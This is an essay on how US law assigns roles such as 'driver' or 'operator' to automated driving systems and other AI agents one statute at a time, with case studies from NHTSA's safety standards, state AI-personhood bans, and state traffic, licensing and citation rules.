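# Assigning legal roles to AI agents one statutory purpose at a time

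## What it means to give software a legal role for one purpose

A legal role is a position named in law, such as driver, employer or lawyer, that carries duties, powers or penalties. Legislatures wrote most of these roles with humans in mind and later opened many to companies. AI agents, meaning software that plans and takes actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction, now drive cars, screen job applicants and place orders. When no human does the work, someone has to decide who fills the role, and courts, legislatures and regulators have mostly done so one statute at a time, sometimes one clause at a time.

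Arizona's rule for driverless cars is a typical example. When such a car drives itself, its automated driving system, the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving on a sustained basis, "is considered the driver or operator". This applies only "for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and motor vehicle laws, according to the text that FindLaw reproduces. So the system is the driver when the question is whether the car ran a red light, but it cannot own the car, and an injured cyclist cannot sue it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) says that American law generally treats an AI system as property, with no rights or duties, which nobody can name as a defendant. Arizona's legislature seems to have given a driver's legal role to something that, on this account, cannot have legal duties.

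### Roles and personhood

Giving software a legal role is less puzzling once we distinguish roles from legal personhood. Legal personhood is the general capacity to hold rights and duties, to sue and to be sued. Humans, corporations and cities all have it. A role is much narrower. For example, a woman who loses her driving licence loses a role but is still a legal person.

Whether something can hold a legal role without being a person depends on what personhood is, and legal theorists disagree about that. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the two leading views. On the orthodox view, which goes back to John Chipman Gray and John Salmond in the early twentieth century, a person is anything the law regards as capable of rights or duties. A single duty is enough, so if Arizona's ADS really owes a duty to stop at red lights, it is already a person, though in a very limited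 sense. The legal scholar Visa Kurki instead treats personhood as a bundle of "incidents", such as owning property, making contracts, having standing in court, answering for crimes, and enjoying protection of life and liberty. No single incident is necessary or sufficient. A baby is a person although nobody can prosecute it, and American courts refuse to call animals persons even though the law protects a dog from cruelty and may even let it benefit from a trust.

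Kurki's view fits the driving statutes better, since it would be odd to conclude that Arizona created a new kind of person by amending its traffic code. For the middle ground, Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, cite Claudio Novelli's category of "legal actors", which can bear duties and take attributable actions without being full legal persons. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, would let lawmakers configure the bundle to suit their purpose.

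Arizona's clause can also be read more modestly. Traffic codes say what a driver must do, and those rules apply to no one when the car has no driver. The clause treats the software as the driver so that a police officer can judge the car's conduct by the ordinary rules. The citation may then go to the person, in practice usually a company, who filed the required statement about the car. On this reading, the software is called the driver, but the duty falls on someone else. Utah's version is harder to read this way, and Utah has also forbidden AI personhood outright.

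### What a ban on AI personhood leaves open

Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in 2022. Under its statute, AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment "shall not be granted personhood". The sponsor's first draft covered "animals" and "inanimate objects" without qualification, but as Liebman notes, humans are animals and corporations are arguably inanimate objects. Within a week the sponsor introduced a substitute that added "nonhuman" and protected companies. The final text does not define personhood.

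Utah followed in 2024 with a more carefully drafted law. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity, including the courts and the legislature itself, to grant or recognise legal personhood in eleven categories of thing. The list begins with AI and includes weather. It defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations of an individual", or those of a person other than an individual, such as a company.

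The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or enacted laws of this general kind, several of them copying Utah's list word for word. Far fewer of these bans are in force. North Dakota's legislators, Liebman points out, dropped the prohibition from their bill and enacted a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In Tennessee, the bill tracker FastDemocracy records an April 2026 law under which "person", anywhere in the state code, does not include AI, software or any type of machine. A Kentucky legislator announced a similar bill in September, which would also stop anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, as reported by James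 (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. Other sponsors share that worry, including Oklahoma's, who wanted to keep companies from shifting blame for accidents "onto the AI".

Utah forbids every arm of its government to recognise AI as a legal person, but this ban has not stopped the state from giving an AI system a driver's duties in its vehicle code. The 2025 text of the code on Justia provides that when an automated driving system (ADS) is operating a vehicle, "the ADS is the operator" and "is responsible for the compliant operation of the vehicle". Those words, too, apply only when assessing compliance with traffic law. Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 41-26-104* (2026) has the same wording.

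Whether the two provisions conflict depends on how many of an individual's "rights and obligations" a thing must have to be a legal person. If it must have all or most of them, one traffic duty is far from enough, and the ban does not apply. If any one obligation is enough, the vehicle code recognises personhood in an AI system. The ban applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it would then override the vehicle code and leave Utah's driverless cars with no operator. Liebman finds the same problem with animals, which have statutory protections in both Idaho and Utah that neither ban purports to repeal. He concludes that the bans fit neither theory of personhood.

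For cars, the whole-set reading is very likely right. Judges are reluctant to find that a general law has accidentally repealed a specific one, and Utah's legislators have kept maintaining the ADS chapter since the ban, most recently by amending *Definitions* (Utah Legislature, 2026). Litigation has not settled the matter. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the ban on constitutional grounds, but a trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 as unsuitable for judicial decision.

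Tennessee's method could affect roles more than Utah's. Many statutes define a role as "a person who" does something. Tennessee has now excluded software from roles defined that way, unless its legislators write a specific rule to include it.

### How a role finds a holder

An assignment starts with a word that its drafters meant for humans, such as "driver". When a machine does what the word describes, a court, an agency or a legislature has to interpret the word or amend the statute. The role holder is the system, company or person that the law then treats as filling the role. The role comes with a duty, which should be backed by a sanction, but an assignment can create the duty without the sanction.

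A statute can give the role to the system itself, as Utah's does. Software has no money to pay a fine, so legislators who choose this route have to assign the sanction separately to someone who can pay it. The role can also go to the vendor, the company that supplies the system. The Transportation Policy Research Center's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2022) summarises a model law under which a company that registers as the "automated-driving provider" for a vehicle becomes its exclusive driver. Another option is the owner, and in 2017 Texas made the owner of the automated driving system the operator for traffic law. The role can also stay with the user. Some systems need a human in the car who is ready to take over, and in Utah such a system remains responsible after it asks for help only until it disengages, when the human becomes the driver.

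The fifth possibility is that no one holds the role. Mukherjee and Chang offer a hypothetical in which a user asks an AI agent, "CreatorBot", for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches "ScraperBots" that copy copyrighted material on a large scale. No one can sue the bots. The user says that the request was lawful and general and that he copied nothing, and the developer says that it sold a general-purpose tool with plenty of legitimate uses. A real court might well reject one or both defences, and Mukherjee and Chang want judges to look past the software to the human choices behind it. But the example shows that a role usually ends up empty because each candidate has a plausible reason why someone else holds it, not because anyone decided to leave it empty.

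An empty role is one form of oversight gap. The term can describe a duty with no holder, a holder that cannot perform its duty, or a breach that no body can detect or sanction.

### Interpretation, deeming and exception

Lawmakers and judges have three tools for giving software a legal role for one purpose. The first is interpretation, in which a judge decides what a word already in the statute covers. A federal appeals court did this in 2004 when it held that whales and dolphins were not "persons" under several environmental statutes. Judges can interpret a statute without waiting for a legislature to vote, but the text limits how far they can go.

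A deeming clause is a provision that tells courts and officials to treat something as a driver, operator or other role holder, whether or not it ordinarily would be one. Arizona's "is considered the driver" is such a clause. The difficulty is deciding how far the fiction extends. In *Ex parte Walton* (1881), an English judge, Lord Justice James, held that a court must work out "for what purposes and between what persons" a statutory fiction applies. Seventy years later, in *East End Dwellings v Finsbury*, Lord Asquith took a broader view. He said that a court required to treat an imaginary state of affairs as real should also imagine its inevitable consequences, unless the statute prohibits this. If a statute deemed an ADS to be the driver and contained no further provision, the ADS might, on Lord Asquith's approach, also be the driver for insurance, for negligence and for the duty to give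 a name after a collision, while on Lord Justice James's approach it might not be the driver for any of these purposes.

Words such as "for the purpose of" or "solely for" confine a legal role to one use and leave other laws untouched. The clause neither grants nor denies the role for other uses, so a judge in a crash case can still decide afresh who was driving. A statute can also limit a role to one part of the code. Utah's definitions for automated driving systems apply only "as used in this chapter", where a "human driver" must be a natural person. To give the same software a second role, a legislature must pass another law. A 2019 substitute bill before the Utah Legislature would have done so for ride-hailing by rewriting the definition of "transportation network driver" to cover driverless vehicles.

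An exception removes a duty that seems to make no sense for a machine. Arizona exempts the automated driving system from its driver licensing chapter, and Utah doesn't require it to have a licence. These exemptions are partly housekeeping, but a driving test is also how a state checks that a driver is competent. Exempting software removes that check unless someone assesses its competence another way.

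### One word with several scopes

The same software can therefore be a "driver" under one statute and not under another. An argument by the American legal scholar Walter Wheeler Cook suggests that this difference need not be a drafting error. In 1933 he wrote about the line between "substance" and "procedure", which lawyers drew for several unrelated purposes. He said the habit of assuming that a word has the same scope in every rule where it appears had "all the tenacity of original sin", and he warned against it.

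The same reasoning applies to drivers. A traffic code uses the word "driver" to control how vehicles behave on the road, and software can serve that purpose. A wage law uses the word to protect someone who needs pay and sleep. A court that applied the traffic definition to a wage claim would be answering a question the traffic legislators never considered. Congress allows some of this flexibility in its general definition of "person", which applies "unless the context indicates otherwise".

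Giving a word different scopes for different legal purposes can do harm, though. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" under a federal law against stealing mail, so that the government could punish her, while the law continued to treat her as property. In Liebman's account, she had the burdens of personhood and none of its benefits. Cook's argument shows that a word can have two scopes, but whether a particular split is fair needs a separate argument.

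Contrary to Cook, courts presume that a word keeps one meaning throughout a statute. They have good reason to, because people need to be able to read a law and know what it requires of them, and judges should not pick a new meaning for each clause to suit the result. But the Supreme Court said in *Atlantic Cleaners & Dyers v. United States* (1932) that the presumption can give way, and in *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997) it read "employees" in one section of the federal employment discrimination law to include former employees, although elsewhere in that law the word plainly means current ones. The two ideas conflict most in a long statute or code that uses "driver" dozens of times for different purposes.

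### Agents in law and agents in software

"Agent" is itself a word of this kind. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, adds that both sides must agree to the arrangement. A legal agent acting within its authority can bind the principal to a contract, and it owes the principal loyalty. An employer generally pays for harm its employees do in the course of their work. The agent is also answerable in its own right, so a customer it misled about its authority can usually sue it.

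An AI agent cannot agree to anything in this sense, and it has no assets to lose. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Legally, then, there is only a user and a tool, but the everyday phrase "AI agent" suggests a second party who might share the blame. It also wrongly suggests that the whole law of agency applies automatically. In practice, it is important to distinguish the vendor, a company that can be its customer's legal agent, from the software, which remains a product, and the phrase obscures that difference.

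Some scholars doubt that agency law would help much, even by analogy. Brensing cites Simon Chesterman's view that it stops being useful where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble. Roman law offers a more encouraging precedent, though it comes from slavery. Mukherjee and Chang recount that enslaved people had no legal personhood, but many of them managed a fund called a *peculium* and traded with it. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, and liable up to the fund's value for other deals that concerned the fund. In both cases the creditor sued the master.

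## Vehicle safety standards: deciding who the "driver" is clause by clause

In the United States, state law mostly governs how people drive, and federal law governs how manufacturers build cars. The federal rules are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), a numbered series covering parts from brakes to sun visors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces them.

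The standards mention the driver constantly but, unlike a traffic code, impose no duties on the driver. They use the word to specify where the manufacturer must put a switch, who must be able to see a warning light, or which seat to measure from. So if software becomes the driver under these standards, it doesn't take on any duty. The manufacturer keeps the duty, but what it has to build changes.

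### Google's two lists

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car it was developing without a steering wheel or pedals. Google wanted to leave these controls out because passengers might use them to override the software, which Google expected to make safer decisions. The regulations define the driver as the occupant sitting "immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody in Google's car would be sitting there.

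Google suggested three readings. "Driver" could be meaningless for such a car, so that provisions mentioning a driver did not apply. It could mean the software. Or the "driver's position" could mean the front left seat, even if the person sitting there could not control the car. Google attached two lists of provisions. For the first, mostly about controls such as turn signals and the accelerator, it wanted the software to be the driver. For the second, mostly about warning lights, seats and measurements, it wanted the driver to be whoever sat in the front left seat.

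NHTSA's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, applied the same reading of "driver" to both lists in his reply of 4 February 2016. Because no occupant could drive the car, not even the person in the front left seat, NHTSA (2016) took the driver to be "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

NHTSA departed from this reading only where "driver" identifies a part of the car. Standard 110, for example, puts the tyre information placard on the "driver's side" pillar, and several crash standards locate doors and pillars by the driver's seat. These provisions made up about a third of the second list. NHTSA let Google follow custom and read them as meaning the left side, without making anyone the driver.

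Reading "driver" to include software is a stretch. Software is not an occupant and does not sit in a seat, so on a literal view Google's car had no driver, as Google's first suggestion assumed. NHTSA said that an interpretation can clarify a rule but cannot substantively change it, and dropping dozens of requirements would presumably have been such a change. NHTSA also limited its answer to the facts in Google's letter and reserved the right to revise it.

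The letter also shows how little a legal role has to do with personhood. NHTSA treated the software as the driver of Google's car while classifying it as an item of motor vehicle equipment, the same legal category as a headlamp.

### Why naming the driver did not settle compliance

NHTSA told Google in its letter that it could not yet treat the car as compliant with most of the provisions Google had asked about. Fortune (2016) nevertheless called the letter "a major step toward ultimately winning approval" for autonomous vehicles.

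The reason is that the United States regulates cars through self-certification. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet every applicable standard, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. NHTSA then buys some of the certified cars, has laboratories test them, and seeks a recall if they fail. In 2016 it reasoned that a manufacturer could not certify compliance with a requirement unless NHTSA had a test or some other way to check it.

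The foot brake raised a simpler problem because Standard 135 requires the main brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA agreed that the software was the driver here, but noted that it has neither feet nor hands. Even if Google's car met every stopping distance in the standard, it would still lack the required pedal. Google would have to wait for a new rule or ask for an exemption.

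Standard 101 has more flexible wording. It requires controls to be "operable by" the driver and warning lights to be "visible to" the driver. NHTSA accepted that software could operate the controls without physical switches. An inspector can check a conventional car by sitting in the seat, fastening the belt and reaching for the switch, but NHTSA had no equivalent test for a computer. It would have to write a rule defining both phrases for software.

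Standard 111, on rear visibility, was harder to apply. It requires mirrors and a camera image that show the operator certain areas behind the car. Google proposed that its car should comply if its sensors gave the software at least as much information as a human would get from the mirrors and camera image. NHTSA agreed that the information could go to the software. However, the standard measures the view from the driver's eyes, and a camera on the bumper covers a different area from a mirror inside the car. Even after the driver is identified, someone would have to decide how well the software must detect what is behind the car.

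Naming the software as driver created an obstacle to certifying the windscreen wipers. Standard 104 defines a reference line that runs through the centre of the driver's seat. Google had put this provision on its second list, where the line would have been measured from the front left seat. With software as the driver, there was no driver's seat to measure from, and NHTSA concluded that Google "could not certify to this provision as written". It also wondered whether such a car needed wipers. Ten years later, NHTSA (2026) proposed deleting the definition of the line because nothing else in the standard uses it. If that was already true in 2016, the missing seat did not affect any of the standard's requirements.

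The assignment did help with some clauses. NHTSA had previously read Standard 108, on lamps, as forbidding a car to flash its hazard lights automatically, because the device that flashes them must be "driver controlled". If the software is the driver, automatic flashing meets that requirement.

Elsewhere, treating the software as the driver removed a protection. Standard 208 requires a warning when the person in the driver's seat has not fastened the seat belt, but software has no seat belt to fasten. The standards had used "driver" to cover both the operator of the car and an occupant who could be injured in a crash. NHTSA recommended that Google sound a warning for any occupied seat with an unfastened belt, but a recommendation is weaker than the requirement it would replace.

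### Certifying what NHTSA cannot test

NHTSA withdrew part of the letter in December 2020. It still treated the software as the driver but dropped the claim that a manufacturer can certify only what NHTSA can test. NHTSA (2020) now read the governing statute as imposing two separate duties: the vehicle must comply, and the manufacturer must use "reasonable care" in certifying that it does. Neither duty depends on whether NHTSA can run its own test. That had been the agency's position since the early 1970s, and the 2016 letter had departed from it without acknowledging the change. Some manufacturers had continued to certify vehicles that NHTSA could not fully test, while others felt that the letter prevented them from doing so.

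NHTSA illustrated the difference with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The official test under Standard 126 uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern, so nobody can run it on a car without a steering wheel. That alone prevented certification under the 2016 letter, but under the 2020 notice the manufacturer can rely on a simulation or some other way of controlling the car, if this reasonably shows that the system performs as the standard requires.

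The brake pedal stayed compulsory because Standard 135 requires the car to have one, as well as using it in the test, so a manufacturer cannot certify a car without it. The rules for controls and warning lights are less clear, but a manufacturer with good engineering evidence could presumably now certify that its software can operate everything Standard 101 lists.

This solved the manufacturers' problem but moved the difficulty to enforcement. NHTSA acknowledged that a manufacturer may be able to certify compliance that the agency cannot verify with its own tests. It said it could instead demand the manufacturer's evidence, repeat the manufacturer's tests, run whatever parts of the official test still work, or open an investigation. It can still order a recall, and a company that certified carelessly can face civil penalties.

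These powers are harder to use. A failed official test is enough by itself for NHTSA to pursue a violation. Without an official test, its engineers may have to argue with a company about the company's own simulation, and a breach is more likely to go undetected, which is one form of oversight gap.

### From the driver to the steering wheel

In March 2022 NHTSA amended its crash protection standards and added a definition of "manually operated driving controls", which is quoted in its *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026). The controls must let an occupant steer the car or control its speed continuously in real time, and they must be positioned so that an occupant can use them, whether or not anyone is doing so.

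A regulator can now check whether the car has a steering wheel, which is much easier than deciding who is driving it. The definition also classifies some cars differently than a test based on who is driving would. A driverless taxi converted from an ordinary car still has manual controls, so it must keep its mirrors, wipers and brake pedal even if software drives it on every trip.

NHTSA's 2026 proposals depend on this definition. Standard 102 requires a display of the selected gear in view of the driver, and in 2016 NHTSA agreed that this driver was the software. A single-clause proposal published in March would remove the requirement for vehicles without manual controls. The display exists to stop people from shifting into the wrong gear, and the ADS, which does the shifting, already has the information. A second March proposal would exempt the same vehicles from the standards on wipers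 and defrosters, which exist to let a person see through the windscreen. The National Law Review describes a further proposal that would let manufacturers put the tyre placard on the left of a car that has no "driver's side", much as NHTSA allowed Google to do.

The brake proposal followed on 26 June. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that NHTSA would drop the brake pedal requirement for cars without manual controls but keep the stopping-distance requirements. The car's on-board systems would have to apply the brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely on a remote command. In October NHTSA announced its proposal on lamps, which would remove some outdated requirements. Carter's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (2026) reports that it also includes specifications for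 cyan lights on vehicles with automated driving systems.

None of the 2026 changes appears to be final. Around the end of July, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* still listed the changes on gear displays, wipers, placards and brakes as proposals. The agency had only announced that it intended to amend the standards on controls, mirrors and stability control. Comments on the lamps proposal were due by 25 November, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels*. A manufacturer that wants to sell a car without a brake pedal still needs an exemption.

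The exceptions come close to Google's first suggestion in 2015, that provisions about a driver should not apply to a car without one. But NHTSA is now changing the text openly, with public comment, and has to explain for each standard why the safety need has gone. That is a better way to reach the result than a letter to one company, though it has taken more than a decade, partly because so many rules assume a human driver. In a research project described in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*, the agency reviewed 81 standards to see how they apply to unconventional designs.

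### What is left to oversee

Regulators face different problems depending on whether they treat the software as the driver or remove the requirement. If the software is the driver who must be able to see behind the car, someone still has to show that it can see well enough. NHTSA had no test for this in 2016, but that gap was visible and kept the car from being certified. If NHTSA removes the requirement instead, there is nothing left to test or breach. That is harmless when the need has disappeared, as it seems to have with the gear display. When the need has only moved to another part of the car, something else has to cover it.

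Wipers are the clearest case. Software relies on sensors rather than a view through the windscreen, but rain, mud and frost can block sensors too. NHTSA warned in its March proposal that failing to monitor the sensors and clear obstructions "could constitute a vehicle safety defect". The duty therefore still falls on the manufacturer, and the sanction is a recall.

The existing rules require a defroster to clear 80% of the windscreen's critical area within 20 minutes. NHTSA's proposal contains no comparable figure for a frosted sensor, and the only test under defect law is whether the risk is unreasonable, which is often decided after something has gone wrong. NHTSA said in 2020 that failing to meet a standard is evidence of a defect, while meeting one protects the manufacturer from a defect finding on that measurement alone. Without a standard for sensors, NHTSA loses its easiest evidence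 and manufacturers lose some certainty about what is expected of them.

The brake proposal avoids most of this, because NHTSA separated the purpose of the rule from the means. The car would no longer need a brake pedal, but it would still have to stop as quickly as any other. NHTSA treats the warning light for brake faults similarly. In 2016 it thought that the warning should go to the software, as the driver, and said only that people in the car might benefit from one. It now proposes that people in every seat must be able to see the light, so that they can decide whether to use the vehicle.

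A passenger who sees the light can get out if the car hasn't set off, but may not be able to do anything at 60 miles an hour. Sidley points to a footnote in which NHTSA takes "no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop. The agency intends to address this through its power over defects and, later, through performance standards.

Exemptions are a third route, with more supervision than the other two. To sell an exempted car, a company must satisfy one of four statutory grounds, for example that the car is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. NHTSA must invite public comment, and it can attach conditions. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a newer approach in which the agency can change those conditions as the driving system improves or as safety problems appear. Under this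 approach, NHTSA granted Zoox, a robotaxi company, an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once the standards have changed. The conditions attached to those exemptions would then end too, and federal officials would no longer examine such a car before a company puts it into commercial service.

This loss is limited because exemptions were not designed to supervise software. A company needs one because its car lacks equipment such as a pedal or a mirror. A driverless taxi with an ordinary steering wheel can meet every existing standard, so it needs no exemption and carries no federal conditions, even if its software drives worse than that of a car without one. Missing equipment is therefore a poor basis for deciding which cars' driving to supervise. NHTSA has one tool that covers both kinds of car,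 a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Before that order, the agency often learned of such crashes from the press or local officials.

None of the methods tests whether the software drives well. NHTSA concedes that its brake proposal covers only whether a car can brake, not whether it brakes when it should. The federal standards never had to cover how well humans drive, because the states license human drivers. NHTSA has begun work on performance standards for automated driving, with a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather the data. The law firm Crowell reports that the agency has withdrawn AV STEP, a voluntary evaluation programme for companies that make or operate automated vehicles. Until the new standards exist, federal supervision of the driving itself depends mainly on crash reports, defect investigations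 and recalls.

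## Traffic law: who is the operator, who is licensed and who gets the ticket

Unlike the federal equipment standards, state traffic codes impose duties directly on drivers. A driver must stop at red lights and pull over for fire engines, and may be fined or lose their licence for failing to do so. To apply such a code to a driverless car, a state has to decide who the driver is, whether that driver needs a licence, and who is responsible for a violation. A human driver is also the one who needs the licence and answers for violations, but these roles can be separated when software drives, and states have assigned them in different ways.

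More than 20 states let companies deploy at least some vehicles without a licensed driver on board, according to the July 2026 version of *Highly automated vehicles* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, keeps this table of state rules.

### How four states word it

Arizona's statute, as published on FindLaw, makes the automated driving system (ADS) the driver for assessing compliance with traffic law. It also treats the system as performing electronically every physical act the law requires of a driver, which avoids the trouble Google had with the foot brake. Police can give the ticket to whoever filed the required statement that the car can obey traffic laws, normally a company.

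Police do not always use this power. In June 2024 a Phoenix officer stopped a Waymo robotaxi that had driven into the oncoming lane. The officer did not issue a ticket. According to the dispatch record, the officer could not issue a citation to a computer. Arizona law allowed police to cite the company instead.

Texas gives the role to the company from the start. The Texas Transportation Code's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2017) makes "the owner of the automated driving system" the operator "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and motor vehicle laws, whether or not the owner is in the car. But the same section considers the system itself to be licensed, presumably so that no other law requiring a licensed operator would keep the car off the road.

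That was the wording after the 2023 legislative sessions. Under a requirement Texas added in 2025, a company now needs authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries passengers or goods commercially in vehicles with no human driver.

Florida, like Arizona, deems the ADS to be the operator, but for its whole traffic chapter unless the context requires otherwise. This is broader than assessing compliance, because the chapter also covers what an operator must do after a crash, such as giving a name and helping the injured. Software can't do much of that, so Florida's legislators added provisions that let the owner, or someone acting for the owner, meet these duties by promptly contacting the police. The deeming clause does not name anyone to pay when the software runs a red light. (Tennessee's clause is wider still and extends to an owner's liability for a crash.)

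North Carolina has the simplest rule. The registered owner of a fully autonomous vehicle is responsible for its moving violations, such as speeding. An officer only needs to look up the registration and doesn't have to work out who or what was driving.

These differences hardly matter for a robotaxi company that owns the cars, runs the software and files the paperwork, but they would matter a lot to a family that bought a driverless car. If the car ran a red light in North Carolina, the family would get the ticket, although they could not change how the software drives. In Texas, the ticket would go to the owner of the driving system, probably the vendor, because car companies usually license software to their customers instead of selling it. In Arizona, it would depend on who had filed the statement.

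If a ticket is meant to give someone a reason to improve the driving, the Texas rule is the best of these, because the vendor can fix the software for every car at once. But the North Carolina rule is easier to enforce. Police can find a registered owner in seconds, whereas a court might have to read a software contract to find out who owns a driving system.

### A licensed driver that nobody has examined

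Because federal law covers equipment and the states examine drivers, each level of government can assume that checking the software's driving is the other's job. Arizona exempts the software from licensing and Texas deems it licensed, so in both states it can drive without an examination. The duty to drive competently still exists, but no official has to check beforehand that the software can meet it.

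A deemed licence also lacks most of what makes a licence useful to a regulator. A human's licence has an expiry date, a record of offences and sometimes conditions, such as wearing glasses, and the state can take it away. The Texas clause has no procedure for taking away the software's deemed licence. The 2025 law fills this gap by letting the department suspend or restrict the company's authorisation instead. But applicants get that authorisation largely based on their own written statements, much as in Arizona.

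A driving test might not help. The usual road test lasts perhaps 20 minutes, which is enough only because the examiner can take most of a human's abilities for granted. A teenager who can handle a few junctions can presumably also recognise a fallen tree or a police officer waving traffic away. Software might drive the test route perfectly and then fail at something no human would get wrong.

A state's power to set a more suitable test may depend on whether the software counts as a driver or as equipment. Testing a driver looks like licensing, which belongs to the states. Testing equipment looks more like setting a vehicle performance standard, and federal law bars states from setting their own standard for any aspect of performance that a federal one already covers. No federal standard covers the driving itself yet, so states have room to act, though they may lose some of it once NHTSA issues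 one.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run the state licensing agencies, publishes voluntary guidelines on automated vehicles. The guidelines recommend permits for testing, training for human test drivers and plans for dealing with the police. Their licensing advice covers humans, including how to examine an applicant whose car can park itself, but does not include an examination for the software.

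Two states have something like a learner's period. According to the IIHS table, Arkansas requires a licensed driver in the vehicle for the first six months of a company's programme. Kansas requires one for the first 12 months, except in vehicles that have no manual controls or are not meant to carry people. A human on board can prevent some accidents, but completing the period is not equivalent to passing a driving test.

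California comes closest to examining the software. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to get a permit before it offers rides or sells driverless cars to the public. The company must first complete at least 50,000 miles of autonomous testing on public roads, covering the conditions in which the cars will operate. For heavy trucks, the minimum is 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without. The company must report the collisions and braking events from its testing, and any times a driverless car got stuck. It must also describe its "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. The DMV can consult outside experts about the safety case and approves the permit only if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk.

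For cars, the mileage requirement is modest. Americans drive roughly half a million miles for every crash that police record and about 80 million miles for every road death. A test of 50,000 miles can expose frequent mistakes, but it provides very little evidence about serious crashes. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case, which the company writes. The company also certifies that the system is designed to obey the Vehicle Code and that the company is satisfied the cars are safe. Whoever signs these documents does so under penalty of perjury, but the company is still in effect assessing its own cars, and the DMV reviews that assessment.

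In some ways the permit is more precise than a human's licence. It specifies road types, areas, hours and difficult conditions such as fog. A company must apply again before it operates on a new type of road, in a new area, or more than 15 miles per hour above the approved maximum speed. For a car, the new application requires at least 25,000 more test miles.

A new version of the software is not on the list of changes that require a new application, so a company can replace the software that drives the vehicle and keep its permit, which has no expiry date. This makes sense because updates often fix dangerous behaviour, and making each one wait for approval would leave known faults on the road for longer. The DMV also requires companies to supply updates at least once a year and whenever they are needed for safety. But after a few years of updates, the software in use may have little in common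 with the system that the DMV approved.

### Parking tickets but no traffic tickets

Since 2012, California has defined the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. The definition applies only within the Vehicle Code's division on autonomous vehicles, and the rules of the road are in another division. Otherwise it could have made Waymo the operator of its robotaxis, since "person" in the code includes companies. The rules of the road place duties on drivers, and police read them as leaving no driver to cite when a robotaxi broke them.

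The consequences became widely known in September 2025, when police on a drink-driving patrol in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo they had seen make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. The police department said its citation books had no box for "robot". Because nobody was at the wheel, the officers let the car go without a ticket and told the company about the error.

Parking tickets are different because the registered owner has to pay them, whoever parked the car. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports from city data that Waymo received 4,178 tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026, a total of 8,309 tickets and $957,008 in fines. It received 589 in all of 2024.

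So Waymo held the legal role of owner and was fined, but the fines have not obviously changed how its cars park. Waymo was getting more than 100 tickets a week, at an average of about $115 each. Part of the increase in tickets comes from growth, since the company's Bay Area fleet went from more than 800 cars to more than 1,200 in about a year. Waymo says it is cooperating with the city and learning from the cars' mistakes. Still, a large company may simply treat a $115 fine as a cost of picking up a passenger.

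### What follows a notice of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has let California police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for moving violations by driverless cars. The notice is much weaker than an ordinary ticket, although *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* presents it as the end of a period in which driverless cars broke traffic rules without penalty.

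An officer who sees what looks like a violation writes a notice recording the alleged offence, the date, time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the automated system was driving. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. An officer who doesn't stop the car must send copies to the DMV and the company within 72 hours of the incident.

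The company has 72 hours from receiving the notice to forward it to the DMV. If the driving put people at risk of injury, the officer can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, warns that the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that misses the deadline.

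The officer doesn't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice after a traffic stop, so the department may first hear of the violation from the company that has the most to lose. The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives the notice, and it isn't clear when that happens if an officer leaves the notice in an empty car. The statute itself counts the 72 hours from when the notice is issued, although it lets the DMV choose another deadline. A company that hid a notice could lose its permit, but the DMV would only catch it by comparing the company's records with those of the police.

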